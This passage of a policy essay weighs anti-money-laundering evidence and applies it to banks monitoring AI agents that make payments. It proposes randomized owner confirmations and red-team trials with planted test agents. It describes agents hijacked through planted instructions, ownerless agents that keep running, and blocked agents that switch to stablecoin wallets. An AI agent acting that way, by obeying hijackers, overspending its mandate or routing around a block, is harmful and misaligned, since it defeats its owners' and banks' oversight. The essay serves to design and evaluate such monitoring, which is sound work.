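Judge and Kashyap instead imagine that the United States had never adopted AML rules. They think investigations would be more expensive and less successful, and that the country would have had fewer options when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Banks used their AML systems to find the assets of sanctioned Russians, and by March 2023 an international task force had blocked or frozen more than $58 billion. FinCEN searched 7,000 bank reports and found 454 that described transactions linked to oligarchs, officials and other sanctioned people. Most of these mentioned guidance that FinCEN had recently sent to banks, so the banks seem to have been reading it.

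The Russian example is encouraging for using AML systems for new purposes because they adapted quickly. But the banks had a list of names to look for, and nobody has such a list for misbehaving agents.

Judge and Kashyap conclude that the anti-money-laundering system is an obvious improvement on having no rules but falls "far short of what is possible". Their best evidence that it falls short is money recovered by other means. From 2009 the IRS offered lower penalties to taxpayers who confessed to secret offshore accounts. More than 100,000 came forward under this and related programmes and paid over $11 billion in tax, interest and penalties. The leaked Panama Papers led to the recovery of at least another $1.36 billion across 24 jurisdictions. Banks had been filing reports for years, but the authorities had not found most of this money.

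Judge and Kashyap's first conclusion is easier to accept than it sounds because it leaves out cost. A system can be better than nothing and still not be worth the $45 billion a year it costs American banks. They suspect that much of that money would do more good elsewhere. FinCEN's 2022 budget was under $200 million, and they think an extra dollar spent on shared public resources, such as a database of company owners, would probably achieve more than an extra dollar spent on compliance at a bank. The same may be true of agents. One good register that every bank could query would probably be more useful than a separate agent-detection team at each bank.

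### Why cost-benefit analysis stalls

Wegner (2024) argues in *Combating Money Laundering through Criminal Law* that governments should adopt a measure only if data indicate that its benefits will exceed its harms, and should check existing measures regularly. AML has never met this standard, mostly because nobody can measure the benefits.

Ferwerda tried harder than most to measure whether AML works. Researchers sent questionnaires to ministries, supervisors, police and banks in 27 EU countries, and interviewed many of them. They first needed to know the goal of AML, but officials disagreed about whether it was to reduce laundering, fight drug crime, stop tax evasion, confiscate assets or comply with the international rules. Levi (2020), in *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences*, raises a similar doubt about whether the target is laundering itself or the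 crimes behind it.

Progress toward even a simple goal is hard to measure. If banks file more suspicious activity reports, laundering may have increased. It may also have fallen because criminals have noticed that banks are catching more of them, or stayed the same while banks bought better software.

No country could supply all the data, so Ferwerda combined the answers into an imaginary country of ten million people.

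| Item | Best estimate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Cost: work by banks and other firms | €22.1 million | One estimate only |
| Cost: supervising those firms | €14.3 million | €0.3 million to €112.2 million |
| Cost: financial intelligence unit | €2.9 million | €0.7 million to €9.9 million |
| Cost: prison | €2.1 million | One estimate only |
| Cost: police, prosecutors and courts | €1.8 million | One estimate for each |
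| Cost: making policy | €0.9 million | €0.1 million to €1.8 million |
| Cost: lost privacy, and delays for honest customers | Unknown | |
| Benefit: confiscated money | €0.5 million | €0.01 million to €1.0 million |
| Benefit: fines on launderers, less laundering, less crime, less harm to the economy and less risk to banks | Unknown | |

The known costs are about 93 times the known benefits. Pol's ratio is similar, at a hundred to one, but the agreement is weak evidence that either figure is right because both calculations omit the same things. If AML prevented even a few murders or a bank collapse, the unknown benefits could be larger than everything else in the table.

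The largest cost figure is also uncertain because it comes from a single Dutch estimate. Ferwerda notes that using a German estimate would have given €93 million instead of €22 million. As for the benefits, Ferwerda lists 25 effects that writers have attributed to money laundering, from distorted prices to more terrorism. Hardly any have empirical support, and some have no traceable source.

A government that starts to monitor agents could avoid part of this problem by choosing a goal first and collecting data from the beginning. It would then know what banks spent before the new duty, which nobody recorded properly for AML. It could also introduce the duty at some banks before others and compare the two groups.

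### The trilemma

Ferwerda's unknown costs include privacy and harm to honest customers. These are central to what Judge and Kashyap call a trilemma, in which governments want AML to be effective, civil liberties to be protected, and everyone to be able to use financial services. Governments could easily have any two. A state that watched every payment could catch a lot of crime and still let everyone have an account. A state that let banks turn away anyone slightly risky could reduce crime without much surveillance. A state with no AML rules could offer both privacy and access.

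Money that migrants send home shows the conflict between stopping criminals and serving legitimate customers. These transfers support many families, but criminals can use the same routes. A bank that earns very little on each transfer may stop serving a whole country to avoid the risk and the cost of the checks. Families then lose the service without any official deciding that they should.

Judge and Kashyap think the present system is so far from its best that governments could advance one aim without hurting the others. They want governments to choose, among equally effective methods, the one that does the least harm to privacy and access. When the aims do conflict, they want elected bodies and courts to decide, rather than technical staff.

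For agents, this favours controls that need little information. A bank can enforce a limit on what an unregistered agent spends without learning anything about the owner's health or politics, while a duty to hand over the agent's instructions and logs could reveal both. If the two controls prevented about the same amount of harm, the limit would be better.

An agent has no claim to a bank account of its own, so an evaluation of access should measure the harm to people who rely on agents. It should report separately how a ban on agents affects disabled customers, because an average over all users could hide most of the harm.

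### FinCEN's proposal to judge programmes by effectiveness

American regulators have also grown dissatisfied with how they judge banks. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule that would rewrite the requirements for AML programmes at banks, casinos, money transmitters and other financial firms. FinCEN says in its fact sheet that supervision should focus on a programme's effectiveness "rather than mere technical compliance". It asked for comments on a similar idea in 2020 and proposed an earlier version of the rule in 2024.

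*From Check-the-Box to Effectiveness* (2026), a summary by the law firm Debevoise, explains that the new version separates two duties. A bank must establish a programme that fits its risks, and then maintain it by carrying it out "in all material respects". If a bank has established its programme properly, FinCEN and the banking regulators would take major action only over a significant or systemic failure to maintain it. McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program* adds that minor deficiencies would not automatically count as a failure.

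The rule proposed in April was still not final in late October 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The Federal Reserve, which had not joined the other banking regulators in April, proposed a matching rule in July. In August, FinCEN finalized a different rule that made American companies' exemption from ownership reporting permanent.

The proposal could make banks more willing to serve agents, because missing one bad agent would be less likely to bring a large fine. But banks still could not ignore agents. Debevoise notes that a bank could breach the first duty by failing to update its programme after its risks changed significantly. A bank that took on 50,000 agent-run accounts without updating its risk assessment might breach that duty.

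The proposal's weakness is that examiners would need a way to recognise an effective programme. Examiners presumably check whether a bank trained its staff and filed its reports on time because this is easy to verify. Without better evidence, they may go back to counting paperwork under a new name. The proposal is also poorly suited to rare disasters. Failing to catch one payment is not normally a systemic failure, but with agents that payment could in principle cause most of the harm.

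### The same detection rate in two cases

A low detection rate matters less if the bank gets many chances to catch a misbehaving agent. Suppose monitoring has a 1% chance of catching any given payment by such an agent, which is about the best estimate of the detection rate for criminal money.

In the first case, an ownerless agent sells translations and pays $5 a day for its servers. Each payment has a 99% chance of going unnoticed, but the chance that they all go unnoticed falls to about 50% after 69 days and under 3% after a year. On average, the bank would notice the agent after 100 days, when it had spent about $500. The bank might stop only one $5 payment, so the interdiction rate would still be 1%, which Pol would call a failure. But the aim was to find out that nobody was in charge of the agent, and the bank only has to notice it once to do that.

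Growth would expose the agent sooner. If it made 20 copies of itself and each paid for its own server, they would make 140 payments a week, and the bank would have about a 76% chance of noticing at least one payment. Even weak monitoring might therefore limit how large such an operation could become.

In the second case, an attacker hijacks a company's agent and has it make a single $50,000 payment for computing power, which the attacker uses to shut down a hospital's computers. The detection rate is again 1%, so the payment has a 99% chance of going through, and there is no later payment to catch. Raising the detection rate tenfold would be a very large gain by AML standards, but 90% of such attacks would still succeed. If one miss could be catastrophic, it makes more sense to hold every payment of that type until a person confirms it, or to have the computing company check its large customers.

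The first case depends on the generous assumption that each payment has a separate 1% chance of raising an alert. In practice, the agent's payments all look alike. If the software doesn't flag a $5 server bill on Monday, it probably won't flag the same bill for the rest of the year. A 1% rate might mean that one ownerless agent in a hundred looks strange and the other 99 never raise an alert.

A bank could make the assumption true by choosing payments at random. If it picked one payment in a hundred and asked the owner to confirm it with a fingerprint, an agent could not avoid the check by behaving normally. An honest owner whose agent paid once a day would get three or four requests a year. Maria, whose agent once made 400 payments in a night, would get about four for that night, so the bank should pick random days instead of random payments for agents like hers. This method is crude, but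 it may be more reliable than any software for finding agents with no owner. It works only where the bank knows that an agent runs the account, and it cannot work for a self-hosted wallet, which has no bank to send the request.

### Planting test agents

A regulator could expand red-team exercises into a trial across several banks. Testers would know how many agents they planted, so they could calculate the share that the monitoring detected. AML has never had a known total from which to calculate such a rate.

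Suppose a regulator places 1,200 test agents at ten banks. Half behave honestly. Of the rest, 200 spend more than their mandates allow, 200 follow instructions planted by a hijacker, and 200 keep paying for servers while nobody answers the bank's messages. Half of each kind are randomly assigned to the new monitoring and half to the banks' existing controls. Senior managers agree to the test, but the staff who review alerts do not know which accounts are part of it. The field experiments on identity checks were so informative because they used the same secrecy.

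A regulator should run the test, because a bank is not legally allowed to tell an outside researcher that it has filed a suspicious activity report. The financial intelligence unit would also need a list of the test accounts so it could remove any reports about them.

If the monitoring found 30 of 100 hijacked agents, the true detection rate would probably be between 22% and 40%. That estimate is imprecise, but much better than the guesses about criminal money. If the monitoring found none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

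The regulator should also measure how long detection takes, since even an hour is too slow for most hijackings. The average time can be badly misleading because it leaves out agents that are never found. If the monitoring found ten of 100 agents in two days each and never found the other 90, the average would still be two days. It would be more honest to publish the share of agents found within an hour, a day, a week and three months, along with how much each agent had spent by then.

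The 600 honest agents would show how often banks block agents wrongly. Testers could record how long each block lasted, whether anyone explained it and whether an appeal worked. They should also follow up blocks that affect real customers, because the worst harms, such as being unable to pay rent, would not show up in tests with planted agents.

Calculating the cost per confirmed case requires real cases, not planted ones. If the new monitoring cost $3 million a year more than the old and confirmed 60 more cases of misuse, each extra case would cost $50,000. The $3 million should include the value of the time customers spent answering questions. The regulator should report each kind of misuse separately, because some kinds are worth much more to stop than others.

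To estimate how common misuse is, a bank could choose registered agents at random and ask their owners to review the agents' recent payments. If it checked 3,000 agents and found no misuse, the true rate would probably be below one in 1,000. This count would miss unregistered agents, but the bank could at least estimate how many there are by asking a sample of ordinary cardholders whether software had made any of their recent purchases.

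Banks might learn to recognise the test agents, so the regulator would have to vary the sums, suppliers and AI models, and use new accounts each time. It should also let some test agents adapt. For example, an agent that loses access to its card could switch to a stablecoin wallet, as a real one might.

### Results that would count against the idea

A regulator should decide before the test what would count as failure, because almost any result can look encouraging afterwards. Several outcomes would be bad news for using AML on agents:

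- The new monitoring finds no more test agents than the banks' existing fraud controls do.
- It flags ownerless test agents about as often as honest ones, which would mean that it can't tell them apart.
- It finds most hijacked agents only after the money has gone and nobody can recover it.
- Wrongful blocks cost honest owners more than the monitoring saves.
- A spending limit and a signed mandate prevent as much harm for less money.
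- Most of the blocked agents complete their purchases by another route.

The last result would be the most damaging, because every bank could report success while the agents kept operating. But failure on one kind of misuse would not show that monitoring fails on the others. If banks did well at finding hijacked agents but found no ownerless ones, they should keep the rules for hijacked agents and drop those for ownerless ones.

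A test of this size could not show that monitoring is good enough to prevent a catastrophe. To be 95% confident that the monitoring misses fewer than one dangerous payment in 10,000, testers would have to try about 30,000 such payments and see it catch every one.
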